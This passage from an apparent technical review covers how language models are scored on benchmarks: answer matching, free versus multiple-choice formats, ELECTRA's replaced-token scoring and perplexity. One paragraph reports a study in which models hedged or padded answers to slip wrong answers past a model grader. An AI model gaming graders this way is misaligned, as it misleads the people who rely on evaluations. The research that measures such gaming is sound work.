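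If two graders each mark 70% of answers correct, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a π of 0.76. For hard problems from the MATH benchmark, a rule-based program could check the answers, which gave the researchers a reliable standard. These are the results for answers from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
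| Answer matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 grading without the reference | 0.72 |
| Choosing from options in the prompt | 0.26 |
| Likelihood ranking | 0.07 |

A very small model that compares answers to the reference answer beats a far larger grader that doesn't have it, because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem. The low values for the last two methods are less informative, because the standard is whether the model's written answer is right, which favors methods that grade written answers. Likelihood ranking also doesn't let the model work through a problem first, which matters much more in hard mathematics than in most commonsense questions.

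For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, two of the researchers graded about 800 answers per test by hand. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. This result covers only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders thought were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. Converting the benchmarks this way removed more than half of the questions.

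Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, even though it requires a second model. With the smaller Llama 4 Scout, it could cost less. Models write longer responses when they see options, often because they solve the problem first and then go back over the options if none matches their answer.

### How reliable the matcher is

Later work mostly confirms that model graders agree with human graders. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 88% to 98% of answers, depending on which model had written them. Agreement tended to be lower where the human graders also disagreed with each other. Giving the model grader a reference answer also makes its verdicts more repeatable. When *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) repeated the grading of 300 answers, 99.7% of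 verdicts stayed the same with the reference and 97.3% without it.

A model might get a wrong answer past the matcher by making it vague or padding it. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had two models write long answers, answers that hedged between several possibilities, and answers that began correctly but then contradicted themselves. In nearly every case, these scored lower on average than ordinary answers. A right-or-wrong verdict is safer than a score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4.1 mini as the matcher, hedging changed only 1% to 4% of verdicts on GPQA-Diamond from wrong to right, but when the matcher gave scores, hedging raised 33% to 49% of them. It also lowered others, so the average score rose only slightly for one of the two models and fell for the other.

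The choice of matcher still needs checking. Gemma 2 2B accepted far more answers than the other matchers, and for some groups of questions it accepted every answer. Size alone doesn't explain this failure, since an even smaller Qwen3 model did well in the tests by Chandak and colleagues.

### Commonsense questions without options

Commonsense questions are harder to convert than exam questions because they often have several good answers. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024) used GPT-4 to select questions that seemed answerable without their options, and then to grade the free answers against the answer key. This kept 58% of CommonsenseQA, 39% of HellaSwag and 38% of PIQA. On 100 answers, GPT-4's grades agreed well with a person's (Cohen's κ, a measure similar to π, was 0.83). The table gives accuracy on the selected questions for five models of that time.

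| Model | HellaSwag, options | HellaSwag, free | CommonsenseQA, options | CommonsenseQA, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.0% | 20.8% | 86.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 24.4% | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.8% | 24.5% | 69.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 69.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.8% | 30.0% | 79.2% | 67.9% |

On HellaSwag, scoring free answers exactly reverses the order of the five models. GPT-3.5 comes first and Claude 3 Opus last, which is an implausible ranking of their common sense. A story can continue in many plausible ways, so matching mostly tests whether a model happens to write the continuation in the answer key. Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their overall ranking for this reason. CommonsenseQA has the same problem to a lesser degree, and GPT-3.5 comes first there too.

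Questions with more than one good answer can't explain every drop in score. GPT-4 falls from 84.1% to 66.2% on WinoGrande, even though items like the one about Robert and Samuel name both candidates in the sentence. Some of that loss probably comes from the changed prompt or the grading.

Model rankings can also stay the same when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on 850 pairs of answers to news questions. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers, but the chatbots ranked in the same order. Success on individual questions may vary more between formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote exam questions as multiple-choice,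 true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before any extra training, GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% of the items in all four formats.

### When several answers are right

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe. An entirely correct answer can share no city with the reference, so it needs its own category, separate from paraphrases and mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a correct answer that a right-or-wrong grader rejects because the references are out of date. To fix this, it gives the grader a note of retrieved evidence, prepared without access to the answer. This suits factual questions, but retrieved facts are less likely to show which of several everyday explanations is plausible.

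For commonsense questions, Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, replace the single reference with answers from many people. They took 101 questions about details that a sentence leaves unstated, such as what tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza, and collected 100 answers to each. They group these answers by meaning, assign the model's sampled answers to the same groups, and compare the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

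D = Σ p(group) × log[p(group) / q(group)]

Here p is the share of human answers in a group and q is the share of the model's answers in that group, so identical distributions give 0. Suppose 60% of people say that water boils in a kettle and 40% say a pot, while a model says kettle 90% of the time and pot 10%. The divergence is then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

On the test questions, answers from another 30 people had a divergence of 0.06, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 without a solved example. The matching method matters here too. Scores from automatic grouping and matching had a rank correlation of about 0.73 with scores from human grouping when the matching used WordNet, a database of word meanings, but only 0.56 when it used cosine similarity of word vectors.

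To get a low divergence, a model has to match the distribution of human answers as well as give sensible ones. A model that always said "kettle" would never be wrong, but it would score badly because it never said "pot". The human answers also come only from English speakers in the United States, so a model could lose points for assumptions that are ordinary elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues point out that where clean water is scarce, people may boil it to kill germs rather than to make tea.

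## Scoring with a replaced-token discriminator

Semantic voting deals with surface form competition by sampling hundreds of answers. Peng and colleagues instead score each option with ELECTRA's discriminator, which classifies every token separately as original or replaced, so a high score for one wording doesn't have to lower the score of another. They call this score Non-Replacement Confidence (NRC), and it needs only one pass through the model per option.

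### How ELECTRA learns to spot replacements

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "I could see my breath because the weather was chilly." The training program hides some of the tokens, say "weather" and "chilly", and the generator, a small masked model, fills the gaps with "weather" and "warm". The discriminator reads the completed sentence and gives each token a probability D of being original. The correct label for "warm" is "replaced". Every other token counts as original, including "weather", which the generator guessed correctly.

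The discriminator's loss is −log D for an original token and −log(1 − D) for a replaced one. If it gives the replacement "warm" a D of 0.9, the loss for that token is 2.30, and if it gives 0.3, the loss is 0.36. Every token adds to this loss, whereas a masked model learns only from the hidden tokens, typically 15% of the text. The large version of ELECTRA, which NRC uses, was trained with 25% of tokens hidden, because at 15% the generator restored so many words that few replacements were left. *ELECTRA* reports that a generator a quarter to half the size of the discriminator works best, possibly because a stronger one makes the task too hard for the discriminator.

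Training on the generator's mistakes may especially help the discriminator on commonsense tests. In *Prompting ELECTRA*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) hid the words "great" and "terrible" in ordinary text and found that RoBERTa sometimes rated the opposite word as more likely. They infer that ELECTRA's generator makes similar mistakes, which would give the discriminator a lot of training in telling opposites apart.

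### Do synonyms still compete?

In one COPA item, a person sees their breath when exhaling, and the correct cause is that the weather was chilly. Peng and colleagues use this item to show how a causal language model can score "warm" above "chilly" because "warm" is the more common word. They argue that confidence in a fact should include the probability of every synonym that would express it, such as "cold" for "chilly", and that perplexity leaves these synonyms out.

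They also say that the scores of synonyms have a correlation of −1 under perplexity, because the probabilities of all words sum to 1. That would be exactly true only if the synonyms' probabilities had a fixed sum. In a full vocabulary, "cold" can also gain probability at the expense of unrelated words. Still, a discriminator's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

But ELECTRA's training does not treat synonyms as correct. If the original word was "chilly" and the generator writes "cold", the right verdict is "replaced", just as it is for "warm". What the discriminator learns about a word therefore depends on how often the word is original and how often it is a replacement. *ELECTRA* derives the rating that an ideal discriminator would give:

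D = P(a + G) / (aP + G)

P is the word's probability in real text given the rest of the sentence, G is the generator's probability for it, and a is the ratio of unmasked to masked tokens, which is 3 when 25% of tokens are masked. The table applies the formula to four endings of "I could see my breath because the weather was", using invented values of P and G.

| Word | P (real text) | G (generator) | D (original) | log P |
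|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | −1.6 |
| chilly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −3.9 |
| warm | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −6.9 |
| purple | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.75 | −9.2 |

"Chilly" is ten times rarer than "cold" but gets almost the same rating, which supports the argument for NRC. "Warm" gets a very low rating because the generator suggests it far more often than it occurs in real text. "Purple" makes no sense here, but the generator rarely suggests it either, so the ideal discriminator rates it about as highly as "chilly". This is a weakness of a score that depends on comparing the generator with real text. In practice, a small generator probably gives most nonsense words too much probability, which would let the discriminator learn to reject them. The formula also assumes perfect training, and the researchers who derived it say real discriminators are far from perfectly trained.

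For a fairly rare word that looks original, the logarithm of the odds D/(1 − D) is roughly log P − log G plus a constant. This resembles the prior-corrected score, with the generator in place of the neutral prompt. But the generator's predictions depend on the rest of the sentence, so subtracting log G removes both the word's general frequency and whatever the small generator can already predict from the context.

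Clark, Luong and colleagues, who also developed ELECTRA, avoid this dependence with a variant called Electric (*Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, 2020). During training, Electric receives the probabilities used to pick the replacements, so it only has to learn P. It can then score a whole sentence in one pass. When used to help choose between a speech recognizer's transcripts of clear recordings, Electric had a word error rate of 5.65%, compared with 5.41% for BERT, which needs a separate pass for each token. But Electric's training pushes its scores for all possible words toward a total of 1, so synonyms would compete again.

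Xia and colleagues also suspect that discriminators suffer less from surface form competition, but they leave the question to future work. A direct test would be to replace words in the options with synonyms, as Niu and colleagues did for semantic voting, and count how often NRC changes its choice. Peng and colleagues didn't run such a test.

### The formula and its sign

For a text of n tokens, Peng and colleagues define the score as:

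NRC = (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ) / n

According to the paper, a higher NRC indicates a better option. The formula has the same form as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, so for a higher NRC to be better, p must be the probability that a token is a replacement. If p were the probability that the token is original, tokens that look replaced would raise the score, and the option with the highest NRC would be the worst one.

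The rest of their paper fits this reading, since it describes the discriminator's training target as whether a word is corrupted. The documentation for *ELECTRA* in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where Peng and colleagues got their model, fits it too, labeling original tokens 0 and replaced tokens 1. In its example sentence, "The quick brown fox fake over the lazy dog", the model outputs 1 only for "fake". The original ELECTRA paper uses the opposite convention, with D as the probability that a token is original. An evaluator who put this D into the NRC formula and picked the highest score would therefore reverse every ranking.

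Even with the right sign, the formula can give a better score to a text that contains an obvious replacement. The table compares two texts of two tokens each, again with invented values.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replacement, p | 0.001 and 0.60 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| NRC, the average of −log p | **3.71** | 3.00 |
| Average of log(1 − p) | −0.46 | **−0.05** |
| Average of 1 − p | 0.70 | **0.95** |

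The discriminator classifies the second token of text A as probably a replacement and every token of text B as probably original. NRC still ranks text A above text B, because the first token of text A has an extremely low probability of being a replacement. The other two averages, which use the probability of being original, rank text B higher.

NRC behaves this way because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero but can't fall below zero. The only penalty for an obvious replacement is therefore that it adds almost nothing to the total. In a text of ten tokens that all have a p of 0.001, NRC is 6.91. Raising one of them to 0.99 lowers the score to 6.22. Raising all ten to 0.002, a change of only 0.001 each, lowers it to 6.21. Small differences between tokens that all look fine can thus outweigh one obvious replacement.

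This may matter less in real items, where a wrong option often makes several words look slightly out of place. Peng and colleagues don't compare their formula with the alternatives, so their results don't show whether averaging log(1 − p) would have been more accurate. All three averages give the same ranking when the evaluator scores a single token.

### Accuracy compared with perplexity

Peng and colleagues compared NRC from the large ELECTRA with perplexity from the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and from two sizes of GPT-2, medium and XL. They didn't train any of the models on the tests. For the first comparison, they turned facts from ConceptNet into simple sentences of the form "A is used to B". The models had to tell true statements from false ones. NRC got 71.2% right, RoBERTa 69.9%, BERT 66.2% and GPT-2 XL 65.4%. On a set of questions about why a given statement defies common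 sense, NRC scored 64.3% and RoBERTa 62.4%.

The gaps are mostly larger on question answering. For each test, the researchers scored the question, the answer or both together, but they didn't score the question alone with GPT-2. The table gives each method's best result and the segment that produced it. The last column compares the two methods on the question and answer together.

| Test | Best perplexity | Best NRC | Lead | Lead with both segments |
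|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% (both) | 82.6% (question) | +7.4 | +3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 45.7% (question) | 51.8% (both) | +6.1 | +9.6 |
| Cosmos QA | 38.6% (question) | 44.3% (both) | +5.7 | +7.8 |
| Story Cloze | 71.7% (both) | 77.1% (both) | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.7% (question) | 38.4% (both) | +4.7 | +6.5 |
| Social IQa | 41.5% (both) | 45.1% (both) | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| SWAG | 74.5% (both) | 77.4% (answer) | +2.9 | +0.9 |
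| ARC-Easy | 51.0% (both) | 51.7% (both) | +0.7 | +0.7 |

RoBERTa has the best perplexity result on every test except ARC-Easy, where GPT-2 XL is best. Choosing the best segment after seeing the results inflates both methods' scores, because an evaluator without the answer key wouldn't know which segment to choose. The last column avoids this problem, and NRC still leads on all eight tests, though its lead shrinks by more than half on COPA and grows on CommonsenseQA.

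NRC's accuracy can also fall to about chance when it scores a poorly chosen segment. On SWAG, it gets 24.5% when it scores only the question, while RoBERTa gets 48.1% from the same segment. Peng and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA treats SWAG's questions as independent of the endings that follow.

### A stronger masked baseline

The size of NRC's lead also depends on how well the evaluator uses the masked model. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues, 2020) scored the question's words with RoBERTa but hid windows of up to four neighboring words at a time, then added up the log probabilities from all the window sizes. When only "toe" is hidden in "broke his toe", the nearby words give a strong clue, so hiding the whole phrase makes the model rely more on the option.

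| Scoring method | COPA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hiding one word at a time | 74.0% | 47.8% |
| RoBERTa, hiding one to four words | 80.0% | 56.1% |
| NRC, best segment | 82.6% | 51.8% |

NRC's lead on COPA falls to 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 questions, and NRC trails by 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA figures cover 611 questions for RoBERTa and 1,140 for NRC. Tamborrino and colleagues also chose the four-word limit because it gave the highest accuracy on the same questions, so their figures are somewhat inflated too. Even so, this comparison doesn't support a general advantage for discriminators over masked models.

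Even the simple version of the baseline has different reported scores across papers. When RoBERTa scores COPA's question words one at a time, Peng and colleagues report 70.6%, Tamborrino and colleagues 74.0% and Niu and colleagues 79.4%. This 8.8-point range is larger than NRC's 7.4-point lead over perplexity on COPA. The three groups probably differed in details such as prompt wording or how they hid words made of several tokens.

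### Common sense or detecting machine-written text?

A language model wrote SWAG's wrong endings, and ELECTRA was trained to detect words that a language model had put into human text, so NRC could do well on SWAG partly by recognizing machine writing. RoBERTa can already do this to some extent. When Tamborrino and colleagues had it score the options without the context, it got 60.6% on SWAG and 50.8% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. It scored close to chance on COPA and CommonsenseQA, whose questions people wrote. The team suggests that RoBERTa gives human writing higher scores because it was trained on it.

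On SWAG, NRC does best when it scores the words of the ending and worst when it scores the words of the question, as one would expect if the wording of the endings is enough to identify the correct one. But NRC beats RoBERTa by only 2.9 points on SWAG, less than on most of the other tests, so ELECTRA's special training doesn't seem to add much there. Scoring the endings with NRC but without the captions would help settle whether their wording is enough.

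Grammar could help in a similar way. *ELECTRA* reports that the fine-tuned model does especially well at judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task the paper describes as closely resembling spotting replaced tokens. A preference for grammatical text would also raise scores on HellaSwag, where many wrong endings contain errors.

### NRC and semantic voting

Peng and colleagues also list results for SEQA, the semantic voting system, which they copied from the paper by Niu and colleagues. SEQA wins on three of the four tests:

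| Test | SEQA | NRC | Questions (SEQA) | Questions (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 79.4% | 82.6% | 500 | 500 |
| Story Cloze | 83.2% | 77.1% | 1,571 | 1,571 |
| Social IQa | 47.5% | 45.1% | 1,954 | 3,525 |
| Cosmos QA | 56.1% | 44.3% | 2,726 | 6,510 |

Only the first two rows compare the methods on equal numbers of questions, and each method scores higher on one of them. SEQA leads by about 96 questions on Story Cloze, and NRC leads by 16 on COPA. However, NRC's COPA score uses only the better-scoring of its two segments, and scoring both would have put it one point behind SEQA.

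The two papers used different sets of questions for Social IQa and Cosmos QA. Without "None of the above", some of the Cosmos QA questions in the SEQA paper have only three options, while Peng and colleagues list four for every question. Both papers tested the token average with GPT-2 XL, which gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. On Social IQa, this baseline scores 46.0% in the SEQA paper and 41.4% in the NRC paper. SEQA's margin over the baseline in its own paper is 1.5 points and NRC's is 3.7, so SEQA's 2.4-point lead over NRC may come from easier questions. On Cosmos QA, SEQA's margin is 19.3 points and NRC's is 8.8, so a real advantage for SEQA is more likely.

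NRC takes far less computation than SEQA. It answers a COPA question with two passes through a 335-million-parameter model, while SEQA generates 500 answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and then encodes them all.

### Prompting ELECTRA on other tasks

Several groups worked on similar ideas in 2022. Ni and Kao (2022), in *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too*, used ELECTRA for classification without any training examples. To classify a film review, they add a sentence such as "This movie is great" or "This movie is terrible" and score only the word "great" or "terrible". The score is 1 minus ELECTRA's estimated probability that the word is a replacement. They then divide each label's score by the total for all labels so that the scores sum to 1. Each score comes from a single token, so they don't need to average across tokens.

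The large ELECTRA model averaged about 8 points more than RoBERTa over Ni and Kao's 15 tasks, which included sentiment, paraphrase and inference but no multiple-choice commonsense tests. On one set of film reviews, it scored 90.1%, compared with 83.6% for RoBERTa. The prompts were different, though. ELECTRA's ended in two exclamation marks, and RoBERTa's came from earlier work. When Ni and Kao gave both models the same four prompts, ELECTRA led by 1.9 to 7.0 points, depending on the wording.

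Xia and colleagues found a smaller advantage with the base-sized models. Without training examples, ELECTRA averaged 3.5 points more than RoBERTa over nine classification tasks. They also tested four multiple-choice benchmarks, but only after fine-tuning on 32 examples, because they considered scoring a whole option too different from ELECTRA's original training. These are the best results for the large models:

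| Test | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.4% | 96.0% | +10.6 |
| Story Cloze | 86.5% | 95.6% | +9.1 |
| HellaSwag | 46.9% | 79.9% | +33.0 |
| PIQA | 64.6% | 72.7% | +8.1 |

The lead on HellaSwag is about three times as large as any other, and HellaSwag is the only one of these tests with machine-written wrong options. This fits the suspicion that ELECTRA is good at detecting such text. But HellaSwag also has four options instead of two, which leaves more room for a difference.

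Xia and colleagues tried three ways of turning many token ratings into one score. They averaged the tokens' probabilities of being original, averaged the vectors behind those probabilities, or used only the rating of a special token at the start of the text. For the large model, the special token worked best on COPA (96.0%, compared with 89.0% for the average probability), Story Cloze and HellaSwag. So averaging over tokens, as NRC does, is not always the best way to use a discriminator once some training examples are available.

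All these methods run the model once for each option. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) instead puts all the labels into one input and rates them together. This saves time, but each label's rating can depend on the other labels.

### What a discriminator cannot do

A discriminator can only judge the text it receives, so it can't answer an open question. Xia and colleagues note that their approach requires far too much computation without a short list of candidates. Finding the best word for even one blank would take a separate pass for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in ELECTRA's vocabulary. Peng and colleagues recommend generating candidate answers with a model such as GPT-2, then ranking them with the discriminator.

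ELECTRA's own generator can also suggest the candidate words. *ELECTRA* reports an experiment that took the generator's 100 most probable words for a blank and picked one with a formula combining the generator's probabilities and the discriminator's ratings. The chosen word matched the original 75.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for BERT.

Model size is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to use the method today. The *ELECTRA* documentation lists only three sizes, with 14, 110 and 335 million parameters. Llama 3 70B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest. Peng and colleagues expect a larger ELECTRA to do better, but they tested only one size. NRC also can't be applied to Llama or GPT models, because it needs a model trained to detect replaced tokens.

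## Which words count: question, answer and stop words

NRC, perplexity and the summed log probability all combine the scores of individual tokens. A token that scores the same under every option can't help separate them, so the choice usually depends on the few tokens whose scores differ a lot. An evaluator can change which tokens these are by scoring only part of the text, leaving out common words such as "the", or giving some words extra weight.

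### Full and partial scoring

The Winograd Schema Challenge, the forerunner of WinoGrande, has 273 questions about sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The model must decide what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each candidate c in place of the pronoun and scored the new sentence with causal models in two ways. In logarithms:

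full score = log p(the whole sentence with c in it)

partial score = log p(the words after c | the words up to and including c)

The words before c are the same for both candidates, so the two scores differ only by log p(c | the words before it). This term measures how predictable "the trophy" is right after "because", before the model reaches "too big". If "trophy" is rare in the training text, this term can outweigh the terms for all the words that follow.

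Switching from full to partial scoring raised one word-level model's accuracy on the Winograd test from 53.8% to 56.4%, or seven more correct answers. On a separate set of only 60 pronoun questions, partial scoring lowered a word-level model's accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, or four fewer correct answers. Trinh and Le consider the smaller set atypical, and report that partial scoring did best on the Winograd test for all ten models they compared.

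They also report that partial scoring corrected 64 of the 102 errors that a word-level model made on this test with full scoring. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tossing a coin would correct about 51. The figure also leaves out the right answers that partial scoring turned into wrong ones. There must have been about 60 of these, because the model's 171 right answers and the 64 corrections would together give an accuracy of 86%, but the best system in the paper reaches only 63.7%.

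Trinh and Le also tried dividing the full score by the number of times the candidate word occurs in text, an early one-word version of the prior correction. This improved full scoring for nine of the ten models on a set of 122 questions, but did worse than partial scoring on the Winograd test. More recently, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) follows *OLMES* in applying partial scoring to WinoGrande.

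Sometimes the deciding words come before the pronoun, as "yelled at" does in "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset". A causal model gives "yelled at" the same probability whichever name replaces "he", so the phrase can affect the choice only as context for later words such as "upset". To score the earlier words, Trinh and Le trained six models on text with the word order reversed. Together, the models reached 58.2%.

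### Scoring the question given the answer

Masked models can score the question's words with each answer option in place. Tamborrino and colleagues prefer this method because the scored words are the same for every option. Differences in the options' length and word frequency therefore don't directly affect the score.

The table breaks down the RoBERTa perplexity results of Peng and colleagues by scored segment:

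| Test | Question | Answer | Both | Question minus answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.7% | 31.2% | 40.0% | +14.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 27.7% | 31.9% | +6.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 38.6% | 33.8% | 37.7% | +4.8 |
| Cosmos QA | 38.6% | 36.1% | 36.5% | +2.5 |
| COPA | 70.6% | 68.4% | 75.2% | +2.2 |
| Social IQa | 37.1% | 41.4% | 41.5% | −4.3 |
| Story Cloze | 61.5% | 67.3% | 71.7% | −5.8 |
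| SWAG | 48.1% | 71.0% | 74.5% | −22.9 |

Tamborrino and colleagues found differences in the same direction on the three tests that also appear in this table. On HellaSwag, they got 37.1% by scoring the question and 58.8% by scoring the answer. Scoring the answer works best by far on SWAG and HellaSwag, where RoBERTa can pick out many right endings without any context. Scoring the question works best on CommonsenseQA, where an option has only one or two tokens and its score depends heavily on how common the word is.

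The CommonsenseQA row also shows that a few tokens can have more effect than many. When the question and answer are both scored, the question supplies about 90% of the tokens, yet adding the answer's one or two tokens lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. Most of the question's words probably score about the same under every option, while a rare answer word can score several units lower than a common one.

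Scoring the question is still sensitive to rewording, because the answer option is part of the context for every score. When Niu and colleagues ran their synonym attack on COPA, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 23.0% with RoBERTa scoring the question. GPT-2 scoring the answer did even worse.

COPA Flipped gets a similar score from an ordinary causal model by putting the option first. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on reversed text, so that the model reads the option and then predicts the question backwards. The reversed models did better than ordinary models trained on the same data on four of 11 tests, including CommonsenseQA, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% and its ordinary counterpart 39.2%. On HellaSwag, the reversed model scored 49.2% and the ordinary one 71.6%.

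Much of the reversed model's lower accuracy on some tests comes from leaving out the option's own probability, not from the reading direction. On PIQA, the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% and the reversed one 57.1%. When Zhang and colleagues added the option's log probability back and divided by the total length, the reversed model's score rose to 70.8%. This fits PIQA's high answer-only baseline. The same change lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 45.1% to 41.9%.

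### A stop word that changes the answer

Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "a" and "it", that many text-processing programs ignore. Zhang and colleagues point out that predictable words, such as "a" or "Kong" after "Hong", can inflate an option's score.

Suppose the question is where a pig goes to cool off, and a model gives these invented log probabilities:

| Option | Token scores | Sum | Average | Average without "the" |
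|---|---|---|---|---|
| the river | −0.5, −5.0 | −5.5 | **−2.75** | −5.0 |
| mud | −4.0 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | **−4.0** |

The model gives "mud" a higher probability than "river", but "the river" has the higher average score because "the" is easy to predict. If the evaluator leaves the score of "the" out of the average, "mud" has the higher average. "The" stays in the text, so the score of "river" is still −5.0.

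In general, if an option has m tokens with an average of A, and the evaluator drops k tokens with an average of s, the new average is:

A − k(s − A) / (m − k)

Dropping words lowers the average if they were more predictable than the rest and raises it if they were less predictable. "Mud" already scores highest by the sum here, so the stop word is a problem only because of the length normalization.

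### The stop-word test

Peng and colleagues argue that stop words add noise because people rarely rely on them for commonsense reasoning. To test this, they removed the scores of articles and pronouns on eight datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | NRC | RoBERTa | BERT | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | +1.6 | −0.8 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Social IQa | +1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
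| ARC-Challenge | +1.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | +0.2 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Cosmos QA | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Story Cloze | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| SWAG | −2.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

NRC's score rises on six tests, GPT-2 Medium's on three, and RoBERTa's and BERT's on one each. Peng and colleagues conclude that NRC makes better use of the words that carry the meaning.

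The effects are small, however. NRC's gain on COPA is eight questions out of 500, and the eight score changes average only +0.3 points. SWAG is by far the largest test, with about 20,000 questions. NRC gets about 560 fewer of them right, while its six gains add up to about 100 questions.

The experiment also mixes two changes on SWAG, because dropping stop words alters the length normalization as well as the words being scored. For its COPA result, NRC scores the question, so the evaluator drops the same words under both options and their lengths stay equal. On SWAG it scores the endings, which can contain different numbers of articles and pronouns. Pronouns may also help identify the right ending, since it has to refer to the right person in the caption. A clearer test would drop the same number of randomly chosen words from each option and compare the results.

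### Key concepts and rare words

CommonsenseQA marks a key phrase in each question, the ConceptNet concept the question was built from. Peng and colleagues gave this phrase extra weight, in steps from 0.25 to 1. NRC's accuracy rose from 51.8% to at most 52.2%, a gain of about five questions, then fell to 51.7% at the highest weight. RoBERTa's accuracy fell steadily from 45.7% to 43.6%.

They attribute RoBERTa's loss to the wrong options, many of which are also neighbors of the key concept in ConceptNet. In the question about catching water in a cup, for example, if the key concept is "river", then a waterfall, a bridge and a valley all fit it about equally well. The part about catching water decides the answer, and extra weight on "river" makes that part count for less.

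GPT-2 Medium stayed between 35.5% and 35.9%, and Peng and colleagues count NRC's larger gain as a point in its favor. But GPT-2 gives the key phrase the same probability whichever option follows, so putting extra weight on that phrase could hardly have helped, whatever the model knows about the concept.

For their word-frequency analysis, they scored each question word in COPA with the right option attached and with the wrong one, then compared the two scores. For words that occur fewer than ten times in the dataset, NRC supported the right option more strongly and more consistently than perplexity did. Its advantage shrank for more frequent words but didn't disappear.

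This fits the claim that perplexity undervalues rare words, but the word counts come from COPA itself. "Hammer" could be rare in a thousand short questions and still be common in the text that trained the models. NRC and perplexity also use different scales, so a larger difference in score doesn't necessarily mean a more reliable choice. Doubling every score would double the differences without changing any answer.

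### When a small word carries the answer

Leaving out the scores of some function words can change which answer the model chooses. Suppose Sam skipped breakfast and lunch, and the options for how he felt, with a score for each word, are "hungry" (−1.5) and "not hungry" (−4.0, −0.5). The averages are −1.5 and −2.25, so the model correctly chooses "hungry", which has the higher average. Without the score for "not", the second option's average rises to −0.5, and the model chooses it instead. Peng and colleagues removed only articles and pronouns, but longer stop-word lists often include "not".

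Pronouns can matter just as much. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few deciding words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If an evaluator scored these two sentences with a causal model and left the pronouns out of the score, only the full stop could score differently between them.

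Prins and colleagues measured how much of the perplexity gap comes from the deciding words in four open base models. On the pronoun pairs, these words accounted for at most half of the gap, though they still contributed more than other words. Full stops also contributed a little in three of the four models. The researchers infer that models rely partly on cues other than the expected ones. They may be right, but a wrong word can also make the words after it harder to predict, which is the effect that partial scoring depends on. Some of the remaining gap may therefore still come from the expected cues.

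Connecting words can affect accuracy even when the evaluator doesn't score them. When Tamborrino and colleagues swapped "because" and "so" in COPA while scoring only the premise, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 64.4%. A word can therefore be useful as context even if its own score is mostly noise.

### Weighting tokens by importance

Weighting every word equally can hide a serious error in a long text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. Under common assumptions about the model's design, if a model can copy one string with near-certainty however long it grows, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with a perplexity close to the ideal value of 1. In one test case, a long row of zeros ending in a 1, the model gets the last digit wrong, but the error has little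 effect on the average.

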